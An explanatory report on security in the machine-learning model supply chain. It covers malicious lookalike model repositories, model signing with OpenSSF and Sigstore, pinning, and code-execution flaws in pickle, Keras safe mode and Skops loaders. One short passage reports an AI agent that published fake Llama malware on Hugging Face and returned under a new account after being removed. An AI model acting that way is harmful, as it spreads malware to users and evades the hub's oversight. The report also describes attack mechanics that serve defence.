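The counterfeit Qwen2 models of autumn 2026 did depend on the loading step. The attackers posed as publishers of small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. If a user allowed remote code, a script installed software that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The security company Pluto Security discovered the campaign and found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. The most popular, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by October 28 and contained no model. Antipov (2026) summarised the company's findings for a Russian security news site in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*.

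Here too, downloads overstate the number of infections, as Pluto Security cautioned. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. After the first reports, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days, and a copy of the main repository was still online when Antipov wrote.

Attackers can replace an account faster than a hub can remove it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case researched by the security company JFrog. On November 24, 2026, an AI agent published a fake version of Meta's Llama from a new account, and five hours later the agent returned under a different name. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

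### Whether any library warns about the publisher

Neither `huggingface_hub` nor Transformers warns about a new account, a lookalike name or an unverified publisher. In the source code, the metadata that `huggingface_hub` requests before a download has no field that describes the account, so the library would have to send the hub another request to give these warnings.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, compared the warnings on five hubs as of October 2025: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. They list warnings about remote code and infected files, and badges for verified organisations on Hugging Face's website, but no warnings about new accounts or similar names. They were studying code execution, so they may not have looked specifically for such warnings.

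PyTorch Hub's client comes closest to detecting such a change. It keeps a list of repositories the user has already trusted, along with a few built-in accounts such as `pytorch`, and it warns or asks for confirmation before running code from any other repository, so the user can notice an unfamiliar name. But the list contains only names, so if a trusted repository's name passes to a new owner, the client runs the new owner's code without a warning or a request for confirmation.

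A useful warning would be hard to design. A spelling check would probably have missed the fake OpenAI repository, because `Open-OSS` is not a misspelling of `openai`. The library could look for a better-known repository with the same model name under another account. That would have caught this fake, but it would also flag many legitimate copies, since users routinely publish converted or compressed versions of popular models under their own accounts. The age of the account is simpler to check and would have flagged the fake Llama. An attacker could get around this check by registering accounts in advance and waiting, but the wait would slow the replacement of deleted accounts.

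### How often developers pin

The best available evidence on pinning comes from Siddiq and colleagues, who studied the Python code that publishers ship with their models. They found such code in 36,697 of the 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories they examined (1.74 per cent), and ran several security scanners on the files that could execute when a user loads the model. One scanner, Bandit, searches Python code for common security mistakes. Its rule *B615* flags downloads from Hugging Face that do not specify a fixed commit. The rule treats `revision="main"` and `revision="v1.0.0"` as unsafe because the owner can move either label to a different commit.

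Bandit reported 3,803 such downloads in the Hugging Face repositories, more than any other problem it rates as medium severity. The same rule produced 983 findings on OpenCSG and 466 on ModelScope.

The 3,803 findings made up 4.00 per cent of everything Bandit reported on Hugging Face. Most of the other findings, 74,298 of them, concerned a minor matter of coding style, the use of Python's `assert` statement, so the 4 per cent is not the share of downloads that lack a pin. Siddiq and colleagues do not report how many downloads had a fixed commit, so that share cannot be calculated from their figures. Bandit found problems of any kind in 2,824 repositories, so at most 7.7 per cent of repositories with custom code contained an unpinned download that the rule could detect.

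These downloads can affect even users who pin versions carefully, because the publisher's code triggers them. A user can pin the first model, allow its code to run, and still receive whatever the second model's owner published most recently.

The figures do not cover ordinary users' programs, and these users may pin more or less often than publishers. Some of them misunderstand pinning. In the roughly 600 developer discussions that Siddiq and colleagues read, developers repeatedly confused `revision` with `trust_remote_code` and believed that setting one automatically set the other.

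## Does the library verify who made the model?

Neither `huggingface_hub` nor Transformers verifies who made a model, and no other mainstream client library appears to do so automatically during a download. Publishers can sign their models, but users have to run a free program themselves to verify the signatures. Few publishers on Hugging Face seem to sign their models.

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account or the hub's servers can replace a model without changing its name. The publisher's digital signature can reveal the replacement, because the attacker would also need the key or login the publisher signs with to create a new signature.

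### How model signing works

The main tool is model-signing, a program and Python library from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped develop it. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, explaining that hubs gave no indication that an uploaded model matched the one its makers had trained. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented the signature format as a standard that other programs can adopt in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

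Signing and verification work as follows:

1. The publisher's copy of the program computes a hash, normally SHA-256, for every file in the model's folder. It skips Git's own files, and the publisher can exclude others, such as the README.
2. It writes a manifest, a list of the files' paths and hashes.
3. It signs the manifest. The publisher can use a private key or the default method, Sigstore, a public signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an account, for example at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to that account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*.
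4. Sigstore records the event in a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to remove old ones.
5. The program saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to verify them in one separate file, such as `model.sig`. The publisher uploads this file with the model.
6. The user's copy of the program checks the signature and the signer. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

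The log entry has a timestamp, so users can still verify a signature after its certificate has expired. Publishers can also check the log for signatures they did not make, but they have to monitor it, because logging such a signature does not stop anyone from using it.

Signing the manifest also authenticates the files as a set. If a publisher signed each file separately, someone could combine the configuration from one version with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives this as a reason not to sign files individually.

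### Example: a model with three files

Suppose a publisher signs a model made up of `config.json`, `tokenizer.json` and `model.safetensors`, and an attacker then makes one of two changes. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| File | Signed manifest | Download with altered weights | Download with an added file |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | `3fa1` | `3fa1` | `3fa1` |
| `tokenizer.json` | `b77e` | `b77e` | `b77e` |
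| `model.safetensors` | `9c20` | `e418` | `9c20` |
| `helper.py` | Not listed | Absent | `51d6` |
| Result | | Verification fails | Verification fails |

In the first case, the attacker changes one weight without changing the file's length. The file would pass the size check in `huggingface_hub`, but its hash would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the publisher's signature would not match the manifest.

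In the second case, the three original files are intact and the attacker adds `helper.py`. All the signed hashes match, but the manifest does not list the new file. By default, model-signing treats this as a failure, whereas `hf cache verify` only warns about extra files. Version 1.1.0 of model-signing added the `--ignore_unsigned_files` option, which accepts such files, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. With that option, the check does not cover the added file, which a program might still open.

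Signature verification also fails if a file is missing. When Red Hat deleted `config.json` from a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model, the program reported "Signature mismatch".

This strictness makes the program awkward to use with Hugging Face's cache. Transformers often downloads only the files it needs, so a signed file may be missing even if nobody has tampered with the model. The program also rejects the symbolic links in the cache unless the user sets the option `--allow_symlinks`. A client library that verified signatures automatically would have to check the files it had downloaded without requiring the others to be present. The format allows this because the manifest has a separate hash for each file.

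Version 1.0 of the command-line program also had a serious bug. After a failed verification, it could still report success and return the exit code that scripts use to recognize a successful command. An automated system could therefore have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### What the user must know in advance

Users have to tell the program whose signature they expect. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, verification has "no sensible defaults" for this setting. For a Sigstore signature, users provide the signer's identity, usually an email address, and the login service that confirmed it. For a signature made with an ordinary key, they provide the matching public key or certificate.

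The command for a Granite model looks like this, with a variable in place of the address of IBM's login service:

```
model_signing verify granite-3.2-2b-instruct \
    --signature model.sig \
    --identity "Granite.Preview@ibm.com" \
    --identity_provider "$IBM_LOGIN_SERVICE"
```

A valid signature proves little unless the user specifies whose signature to expect. The people behind the fake `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` repository could have signed their files with a new Google account. The signature would have been valid, correctly showing that the account's owner had approved the files. Verification would have failed only for users who required the signature to be OpenAI's.

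The expected identity also has to come from a trustworthy source. If users copy it from the model's page on the hub, an attacker who controls the hub can replace the model, the signature and the identity together. IBM publishes the identity for Granite on its own website, so an attacker who controls Hugging Face could not change it.

NVIDIA's instructions provide a less independent check because they tell users to download the company's certificate from the API of NGC, the NVIDIA catalogue that also distributes the models. Someone who controlled that service could supply a false certificate along with a false model. Users who had already saved the genuine certificate would notice the change, but first-time users would not.

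### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each model just before publication, and the catalogue marks the model with a "Signed" badge.

These signatures don't always identify the model's original maker. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue includes Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA released that copy, but it doesn't prove that the weights match Meta's. Without a signature from Meta, users have to trust NVIDIA's handling of the model.

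At NGC, verifying a model's signature is also a separate step from downloading the model. NVIDIA packages many models in containers called NIM, which include the software that runs them. NIM automatically compares the downloaded files with checksums but does not verify their signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how to do this manually. The user finds the model's 64-character profile identifier, looks up the version in a file inside the container, downloads the model, signature and certificate, and runs `model_signing verify`. This verifies a new copy of the model, so the result applies to the files a running container has already loaded only if the two copies are identical.

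IBM's signatures for Granite are experimental, and the company warns that future changes may break the verification procedure. It tells users that, before verifying, they should fetch the complete Git repository and make sure it has no added, missing or modified files.

Google's Kaggle tried a different approach, having the hub sign models for their publishers. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), publishers uploaded models as usual, and Kaggle confirmed their identity to Sigstore, obtained a short-lived certificate and signed the files. Kaggle then verified the signature and displayed the result. Users could repeat the verification in a Kaggle notebook or with the model-signing program. OpenSSF describes the work as an experiment and a prototype, but also lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the standard.

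Signing on upload requires no extra work from publishers, so it is probably the easiest way to get many models signed. But it relies on the hub to confirm who the uploader is, so an intruder with control of Kaggle's login and signing systems could sign a replacement model in the original publisher's name. The public log would show the extra signature, but only someone monitoring the log would notice it. A signature made on upload also cannot reveal changes made to the model between training and upload.

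### Support in hubs and client libraries

Publishers can store a signature on Hugging Face because it is an ordinary file, but the Hub does not appear to verify it. In July 2026, the security menu in Hugging Face's documentation listed malware scanning and signed Git commits but not model signing, which is separate from commit signing. The download code in `huggingface_hub` 1.x does not check for a signature.

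Signatures are "essentially unadopted on Hugging Face today", according to the page for *modelvet*, a small open-source program that checks downloaded models for them. This is one developer's assessment, given without a count. No one seems to have measured adoption by searching public repositories for signature files.

The developers of model-signing designed the library so that hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle could verify models on upload, and frameworks such as PyTorch could sign a model when a programmer saves it. A year and a half after version 1.0, neither has become a standard part of downloading a model.

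Verification has come closer to being automatic in Kubernetes, one of the systems companies use to run models on many servers. Kubernetes starts programs in units called pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that can verify a model before the program in a pod starts. An administrator must install the add-on and mark the pods it should cover. The add-on verifies files that another component has already downloaded.

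KServe, a widely used platform for running models on Kubernetes, downloads models itself from sources that include Hugging Face. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes that KServe verify signatures during the download. The proposal was still under review when the paper appeared, and Kliukovkin found that enforcement during downloads "remains manual" even for NVIDIA's signed models.

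Kliukovkin also measured how much time the hashing would add. A plain download of a 140-gigabyte model took about 37 minutes on the test machine. Hashing the data as it arrived added no measurable time. Hashing the finished files afterward brought the total to about 57 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole model from disk again. These figures leave out the work of checking the signature, which does not grow with the model's size. Speed is therefore a poor reason to omit the check if the library hashes during the download.

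### What signatures add to a hash

A signature can reveal that a model's weights were replaced, even if the attacker controls the hub. An insider at the hub could change both the weights and the hub's hashes, but could not sign the new weights as the publisher without the publisher's key or account.

Signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model only if the publisher signed before uploading and the user knows which identity to expect and refuses an unsigned model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, goes further and concludes that signing completely eliminates this risk, which is too strong without those conditions.

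Refusing unsigned models is essential because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete `model.sig`. If a library verified signatures only when it found them, the altered model would look like any other unsigned model. Kliukovkin's design therefore blocks the model if the signature is missing or the verification program crashes. This would be hard for a general client library to do by default while most models are unsigned, because nearly every download would fail. More practically, the library could let users list publishers who always sign, and refuse unsigned models only from those publishers.

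### Malicious signers and stolen accounts

A malicious author can sign a model as easily as an honest author can. CoSAI argues that signatures still create accountability, because users can stop trusting an identity that has signed a harmful model. This works reasonably well for companies with a reputation to protect. It would do less against people like those behind the fake Qwen2 models, who opened new accounts after Hugging Face deleted the old ones. In those cases, users need a list of trusted signers, because a list of known offenders would miss the new accounts.

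Attackers can also steal a signing key. Sigstore reduces this risk by using temporary keys, so publishers have no long-lived key to protect. But someone who steals a publisher's login can still obtain a valid certificate and sign a model as that publisher. The signing would leave an entry in the public log, which helps the publisher discover the attack but does not protect users in the meantime.

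Temporary keys would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack of 2020, although CoSAI cites it as an example of leaked keys. The attackers inserted malicious code while SolarWinds, an American software company, was building an update, and the company then signed the update itself. Google acknowledges the same limit for models when it says that the guarantee assumes a trustworthy training infrastructure.

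An attacker who controls the hub can also exploit genuine signatures. Kliukovkin points out that the attacker could replace a new model with another one signed by the same publisher, either an older model, perhaps with a known flaw, or a different model. The signature and the identity would both be correct. To prevent this, the user also has to specify the expected model and version, for example by giving the hash of the signed manifest.

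Even a genuine signature may not cover every file in a release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that hides in templates and other supporting files, which publishers often leave unsigned even when they sign the weights. The Mir2k account on Hugging Face activated its malware by changing a chat template, so these files can matter as much as the weights. Signing the complete release stops this attack if the system also verifies all of it before running the model. The OpenSSF program signs the whole folder unless the signer excludes files, so publishers using it would have to leave the supporting files out deliberately.

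### Modified copies of a signed model

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a laptop or a single graphics card. Quantization changes the weight file, so the original maker's signature no longer matches. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) has the same effect.

CoSAI recommends that whoever modifies a model should sign the result. But *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that when someone quantizes a model, their signature identifies who made the smaller copy but doesn't show that the copy came from the original weights. A dishonest quantizer could add a backdoor, and the altered file would still have a valid signature.

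One way to check a quantized model is for someone else to repeat the quantization and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of these, 198 had usable files, but none of the 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the published file byte for byte in a controlled way.

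The missing information was about the software and hardware that had made the file. The type of quantization studied divides the weights into small blocks and searches for a scale for each block, so that small whole numbers multiplied by the scale come close to the original weights. Computers can round intermediate results slightly differently, which can change the chosen scale, and then two honest people get different files from the same model.

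The result of 0 out of 198 shows poor record-keeping, not that the files are impossible to recreate. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so part of the test was bound to fail. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. The published information was not enough to recreate the common 4-bit files. It lacked a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the quantization method used for each part of the network. After Liu and Tsai supplied these details, seven of the eight files matched exactly on a machine with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs.

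Liu and Tsai also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on all the platforms they tested. It increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by only 0.06 per cent. If publishers adopted this setting and signed a record of their inputs, outsiders could check the conversion. They would still have to trust the original weights, because even an untampered conversion may preserve a backdoor in them.

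### Why users skip the check

Verification takes several deliberate steps, and a model works the same if the user skips them. Users could neglect signatures just as they seem to have neglected the mismatched hash that Gu and colleagues found. Usability studies of software signing show that developers' decisions depend heavily on how well the tools fit their usual work, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

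A client library is well placed to check a model's signature because it already handles every file and could run the check before anything opens the model. However, it would need to be told which signers to trust. An organisation might supply a list of approved publishers and their signing identities, but a person trying out an unfamiliar model would probably not have one. If the library recorded who signed the first download, it could detect a later change of signer, but it would not detect an impostor who had signed that first download.

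### What an organisation's badge confirms

Hugging Face also shows verification badges for organisations, which Jiang and colleagues included among the Hub's defences. A badge confirms that the organisation controls a particular web domain, such as its company website. It helps people viewing a model's page tell a company's real account from an imitation.

The badge applies to the account, not to the contents of its files. If an intruder steals an employee's access token and uploads altered weights, the badge remains, but a signature made with a separate key would no longer match the files. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes a setting that lets organisations with a verified domain require administrator approval before people with matching email addresses join. The setting makes it harder for the wrong person to join, but does not check what existing members upload.

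Users can see badges without installing or configuring anything, which is one practical advantage over signatures. But badges appear only on the website, not when a program loads a model by name.

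## Does the library stop a model file from running code when it is opened?

Transformers usually stops a model file from running code when it is opened, if PyTorch is up to date. If a repository has a safetensors file, Transformers opens that, and the format does not store code. If the repository has only a pickle file, Transformers appears to load it with a restricted PyTorch loader, which blocks most attacks but has had two serious flaws since 2025. Keras and Skops, which rebuild whole models from a JSON description, had a combined six flaws that let a file run code. Their developers have fixed all six.

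### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, from a company that hosts software packages, describes pickle as a small virtual machine that keeps its working values on a stack. In an ordinary weight file, the instructions do roughly this:

1. Import a function by name. Here it is a PyTorch function that rebuilds a tensor, the array of numbers in which a network holds its weights.
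2. Put the function's arguments on the stack, such as the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers.
3. Call the function and keep the result.

Python's standard loader imports and calls whatever function the file names, including functions that delete files or start other programs. An attacker therefore doesn't need to find a bug in the loader. The harmful call happens while the file is opening, so a program that inspects the loaded object afterward can't prevent it.

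An intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, attacked the training of models on a big cluster partly by putting code that runs when a file is opened into checkpoints (saved model states), according to PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*. Such files seem to be rare on public hubs. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, monitored more than 705,000 Hugging Face models for three months and found 91 malicious ones, about one in 7,700. Their tool looked for code in pickle-type files and in one older Keras format, so it would have missed other kinds of attack.

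Zhao and colleagues also sorted 15 file formats by whether an attacker can put code in them.

| Risk of injected code | Formats |
|---|---|
| High | pickle and four relatives: marshal, joblib, dill, cloudpickle |
| Partial | TensorFlow's SavedModel, Checkpoint and TFLite; Keras's HDF5 |
| None known in 2024 | safetensors, GGUF, ONNX, JSON, MsgPack, NumPy's NPY and NPZ |

A format's risk can depend on the program that opens it. NumPy files are in the lowest-risk group, but they can contain pickled objects if the loader permits them, and Keras permitted them for weights in NPZ files until January 2025. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, found the fix in Keras's commit history. The developers had not issued a security advisory for it.

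### PyTorch's restricted loader

PyTorch opens saved files with `torch.load`. Its `weights_only` option replaces Python's standard pickle loader with a restricted one. The restricted loader still follows the instructions in the file, but it accepts only tensors and simple types such as numbers and text, and it blocks imports of other functions. Programmers can add their own types to the permitted list.

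PyTorch's `weights_only` option was off by default until version 2.6, released in January 2025. PyTorch had warned users of the change since version 2.4. Files that hold only weights still open as before. A file that holds a complete model as a Python object now usually fails to open unless the programmer permits its types or sets `weights_only=False`. The second choice is quicker, but it restores the unrestricted loader and the risk that the file will run code when opened.

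In April 2025, a flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader was disclosed as CVE-2025-32434, its identifier in a public list of vulnerabilities. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. The researcher who reported the flaw pointed out that PyTorch's own security page treated this setting as safe. Users who had turned it on by hand were therefore still exposed and needed version 2.6, which fixed the flaw and made the setting the default.

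A second flaw followed in January 2026. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. A crafted file can corrupt the program's memory while the restricted loader reads it, which may let an attacker run code. A stricter list of permitted functions would not necessarily help against this kind of flaw, because the damage comes from how the loader handles data. The US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, lists PyTorch 2.10.0 as the version that fixes it.

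The restricted loader is still much safer than plain pickle. An attacker can run code through plain pickle just by naming a function, but needs an unpatched bug to do so through the restricted loader. But the loader has to interpret a format designed to rebuild almost any object, which leaves more room for bugs than reading a plain table of numbers.

### How safetensors leaves out code

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle for weights. A file has three parts: the length of a header, the header, and the numbers themselves. The length takes up the first 8 bytes, as in onnx-safetensors' *Source code for onnx_safetensors._safetensors_io*, a third-party tool that reads the format. The header is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. For a very small layer it could look like this:

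```json
{
  "layer.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]},
  "layer.bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2],    "data_offsets": [24, 32]}
}
```

`F32` means that each number takes up 4 bytes. The first tensor has 2 × 3 = 6 numbers, so it needs 24 bytes, which matches its offsets, 0 to 24. The second needs 8 bytes and runs from 24 to 32. If someone changed the first pair of offsets to 0 and 4,000, the reader would reject the file, because a tensor of that shape cannot fill 4,000 bytes. The reader also limits the header to 100 megabytes so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the machine's memory, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*.

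Nothing in the header can make the parser import or call anything. `layer.weight` is only a label, and the parser never looks up a Python function by that name. The format has no way to express code, so nobody has to maintain a list of dangerous functions to block.

The safetensors reader could still have ordinary bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it in 2023 and found no flaw that led to arbitrary code execution, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. The firm did find missing checks that allowed a file to be valid in two formats, and the developers added those checks. An audit covers only one version, but the safetensors reader is much easier to review than a pickle loader because it is so small.

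### What Transformers does when there is no safetensors file

According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, `from_pretrained` leaves `use_safetensors` unset and turns `weights_only` on by default. In practice, this has meant that the library looks for a safetensors file first and, if it finds none, opens a pickle file, usually `pytorch_model.bin`, with the restricted loader.

Version 5 of Transformers removed the option to save a model as pickle, according to the release notes on NewReleases, but it can probably still load pickle files when a model has no safetensors weights. Hugging Face writes in the documentation for version 5.17.0 that Transformers loads safetensors weights "if they're available", and the notes for a 5.x release, copied on DepScope, discuss users with `.bin` files. However, the user krupali4655 reports in *model weight issue* that a model with only `.bin`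 weights would not load in Transformers 5.x with PyTorch 2.6, and blames a block against CVE-2025-32434. That explanation is doubtful because PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw, and the loading may have failed for another reason.

The publisher chooses which formats to upload. If a repository offers both, the library automatically loads safetensors, the safer one. An attacker can leave out the safetensors file so that the library falls back to pickle, and the user's protection then comes from the restricted loader.

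In response to the 2025 flaw, Hugging Face made Transformers require PyTorch 2.6 or later wherever it uses `torch.load` (Cyrilvallez, *Force torch>=2.6 with torch.load to avoid vulnerability issue*). Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* gives PyTorch 2.4 as the minimum for the library as a whole, so someone with PyTorch 2.4 can open safetensors files but not pickle files. The 2.6 minimum is too low to protect against the January 2026 flaw. Unless Hugging Face has since raised it, Transformers still opens pickle files with PyTorch 2.9, which has that flaw.

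Users can rule out pickle by setting `use_safetensors=True`. Even then, a missing safetensors file may not stop the load at once. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated*, a change from 2023, added these steps:

1. Transformers looks for an open pull request, a proposed change to the repository, that contains a safetensors version of the weights.
2. If it finds one, it uses those weights.
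3. If not, it asks an online service to convert the pickle file and open a pull request, waits, and loads the result.

If the current version still does this, the user's machine never opens the pickle file. But the weights come from a proposed change that the model's owner may never have reviewed, so the user also has to trust whoever made the conversion.

Hugging Face applies a stricter rule in Text Generation Inference, its server program for running language models. Since version 2.0, the program has converted pickle files automatically only if the operator sets the option for trusting remote code. Hugging Face's *text-generation-inference documentation* calls models in pickle format "a huge security risk" for those who deploy them, and explains that the company is deliberately moving its libraries to safetensors slowly to disrupt users as little as possible. Transformers could adopt a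 similar rule, but this would inconvenience people who use older models that nobody has converted.

`huggingface_hub` also has a small loader for programmers who write their own PyTorch models. During a 2024 discussion of that code, bmuskalla implemented the same order. The loader tries safetensors first, then `pytorch_model.bin`, which is a pickle file, and raises an error if it finds neither. The developers postponed adding a warning about the pickle file.

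### A pickle file beside the weights

Model folders can contain pickle files other than the weights. Transformers' `Trainer` class can resume interrupted training from a checkpoint, which includes a file with the state of the random number generator. `Trainer` opened this file without setting `weights_only=True`, according to OSV's *HuggingFace Transformers allows for arbitrary code execution in the `Trainer` class* (2026). On a machine with PyTorch older than 2.6, a malicious checkpoint could therefore run code even if its weights were in safetensors.

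The mistake was easy to overlook because the call was inside a helper whose name, `safe_globals`, suggests protection. The helper permits certain extra types, but on PyTorch before 2.6 it did nothing. Hugging Face's *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution* explains that every other `torch.load` call in the same source file set the option correctly. The fix adds the missing setting, but it only partly protects users of those older versions, who also need to update PyTorch because their restricted loader has the flaw from 2025.

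This flaw affects people who resume training from someone else's checkpoint, a much smaller group than those who download a model to run it.

### How five frameworks save models

Other frameworks face the same problem. Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano compared how the five most used machine learning frameworks in a 2022 Kaggle survey handle it. They read the official documentation on saving and loading models to determine whether each format contains a complete model or only part of one, and whether it stores Python objects directly or a description of the model.

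| Framework | Can run code by design | More restricted choice |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | `.keras` files with `safe_mode=False` | `.keras` files with `safe_mode=True`; weights only |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Training checkpoints, which hold only weights |
| PyTorch | `torch.load` with `weights_only=False` | `torch.load` with `weights_only=True` |
| scikit-learn | pickle, joblib, cloudpickle | Skops; ONNX |
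| XGBoost | pickle | JSON or its binary version, UBJSON |

All five have at least one format in which a file can run code. Most of the restricted options have drawbacks. If a file contains only weights, the user has to find the architecture separately. ONNX, a format shared by many frameworks, represents models with a fixed set of mathematical operations, so it is better suited to running a finished model than to training it further. Many scikit-learn models also have no ONNX version.

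XGBoost has the best trade-off between safety and completeness because its models share one standard structure, a collection of decision trees. Its JSON file can therefore describe a whole model without code. But the file leaves out some training settings, and XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle for distributed training, where those settings matter.

Digregorio and colleagues also compared five model hubs. Hugging Face Hub documents active security measures, chiefly scans of uploaded files, but they found no documented measures at Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub or PyTorch Hub. Kaggle users do get some protection from running models in Kaggle's isolated notebooks. The assessment is a little harsh on PyTorch Hub, whose client prompts users for confirmation before it runs code from an unfamiliar repository.

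Two of the restricted choices, Keras's safe mode and Skops, were advertised as secure and able to store a complete model in one file. Digregorio and colleagues examined their source code by hand and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code as it loaded.

| Library | CVE number | How a file got past the protection | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | The loader accepted an ordinary Python function as a layer | 3.9 |
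| Keras | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | The file used Keras's own functions, one of which turns safe mode off | 3.11.3 or earlier |
| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | Safe mode had no effect on the older HDF5 format | 3.11.3 |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | The check ignored one of the names that the loader used | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | The check and the loader read different names | 0.12.0 |
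| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | One function opened pickle files without a warning | 0.13.0 |

### Keras's safe mode

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive with a `config.json` that describes the model layer by layer. Most layers are standard ones whose code is in Keras, but a Lambda layer runs a Python function written by the model's maker, and the file can include that function in compiled form. Keras 2.13 added safe mode, which is on by default and blocks these embedded functions from loading. Standard layers still load, as do custom ones that the user's program has registered.

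The first flaw let a model file call ordinary Python functions without using a Lambda layer. For each layer, `config.json` gives the name of a class and the Python module it comes from. Keras imported the module and looked up the name. If the name belonged to a plain function instead of a layer class, Keras called it without further checks. An attacker could name a Python standard library function that runs system commands and supply its arguments in the part of the configuration that describes how layers connect.

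Version 3.9 limited these imports to a list of trusted modules, mainly Keras's own, but some of Keras's own functions could still be used to get around the protection. Digregorio and colleagues made a model with a Lambda layer that referred to an internal Keras function instead of containing code. That function turned safe mode off during loading, and the model then called Keras's normal loading function. A researcher at JFrog independently reported a related bypass that used Keras's file download function. The fix allows the loader to take from a module only the types of object that Keras is meant to save, and it blocks several internal functions by name.

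The third flaw was easier to exploit. Keras still opens models in HDF5, its older format, which can also contain Lambda layers. If a user loaded an HDF5 model with `safe_mode=True`, Keras ignored the setting and gave no warning or error.

Digregorio and colleagues reported this to Google's open source security team, which coordinates such reports for Keras. Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team had changed its mind while dealing with the second flaw and now "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". It advised users not to rely on the setting as one and conceded that the name may be a poor one, but said it did not speak for the Keras developers. The developers did fix the reported flaw, in version 3.11.3, by extending safe mode to HDF5 files.

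The two decisions are compatible. Removing a known bypass of safe mode makes attacks harder, and it was clearly worth doing when the setting had no effect on an entire format. Google declined to promise that no other bypass exists, which was reasonable after three flaws in one year, but users will not learn this from the setting's name alone.

Fixes also reach users slowly. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out in March 2025. The new version was downloaded most, followed by two versions from 2023, 2.15.0 with 1.1 million downloads and 2.13.1 with 900,000. Automated systems that reinstall the same version every day can inflate these counts, so the counts don't show how many people were exposed.

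### Skops and its list of trusted types

Skops is a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for sharing scikit-learn models without pickle. Its files are ZIP archives too, with a `schema.json` that describes the model as a tree of objects. Skops trusts a set of common types by default. For anything else the user has to take three steps:

1. Call `get_untrusted_types()`, which lists the unfamiliar types in the file.
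2. Review the list.
3. Pass the approved types to `load()`, which refuses the file if it contains any others.

This depends on the user's judgement, and few people can tell from a type's name whether it is dangerous. The list itself could also be misleading, which was a worse problem.

In one case, the file gave a module, a class and the name of the part of an object to access. Skops checked the module and class, but the loader used the part's name to decide what to fetch. An attacker could therefore start from a trusted object and reach Python's most powerful built-in functions step by step. In the other case, Skops checked a module and function name together, but the loader used only the function name and always took the function from Python's `operator` module, so a user could approve what looked like part of scikit-learn while the loader called something else. Version 0.12.0 makes the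 checked names match the ones the loader uses.

The last flaw was in a feature that writes a model card, a page describing a model. Skops opens the model to write the card, and if the file was not a ZIP archive, it silently switched to joblib, a loader based on pickle. Skops checked the file's contents rather than its name, so a pickle file ending in `.skops` looked fine to the user, but Skops still loaded it with joblib. Since version 0.13.0, Skops switches to joblib only if the user sets `allow_pickle`.

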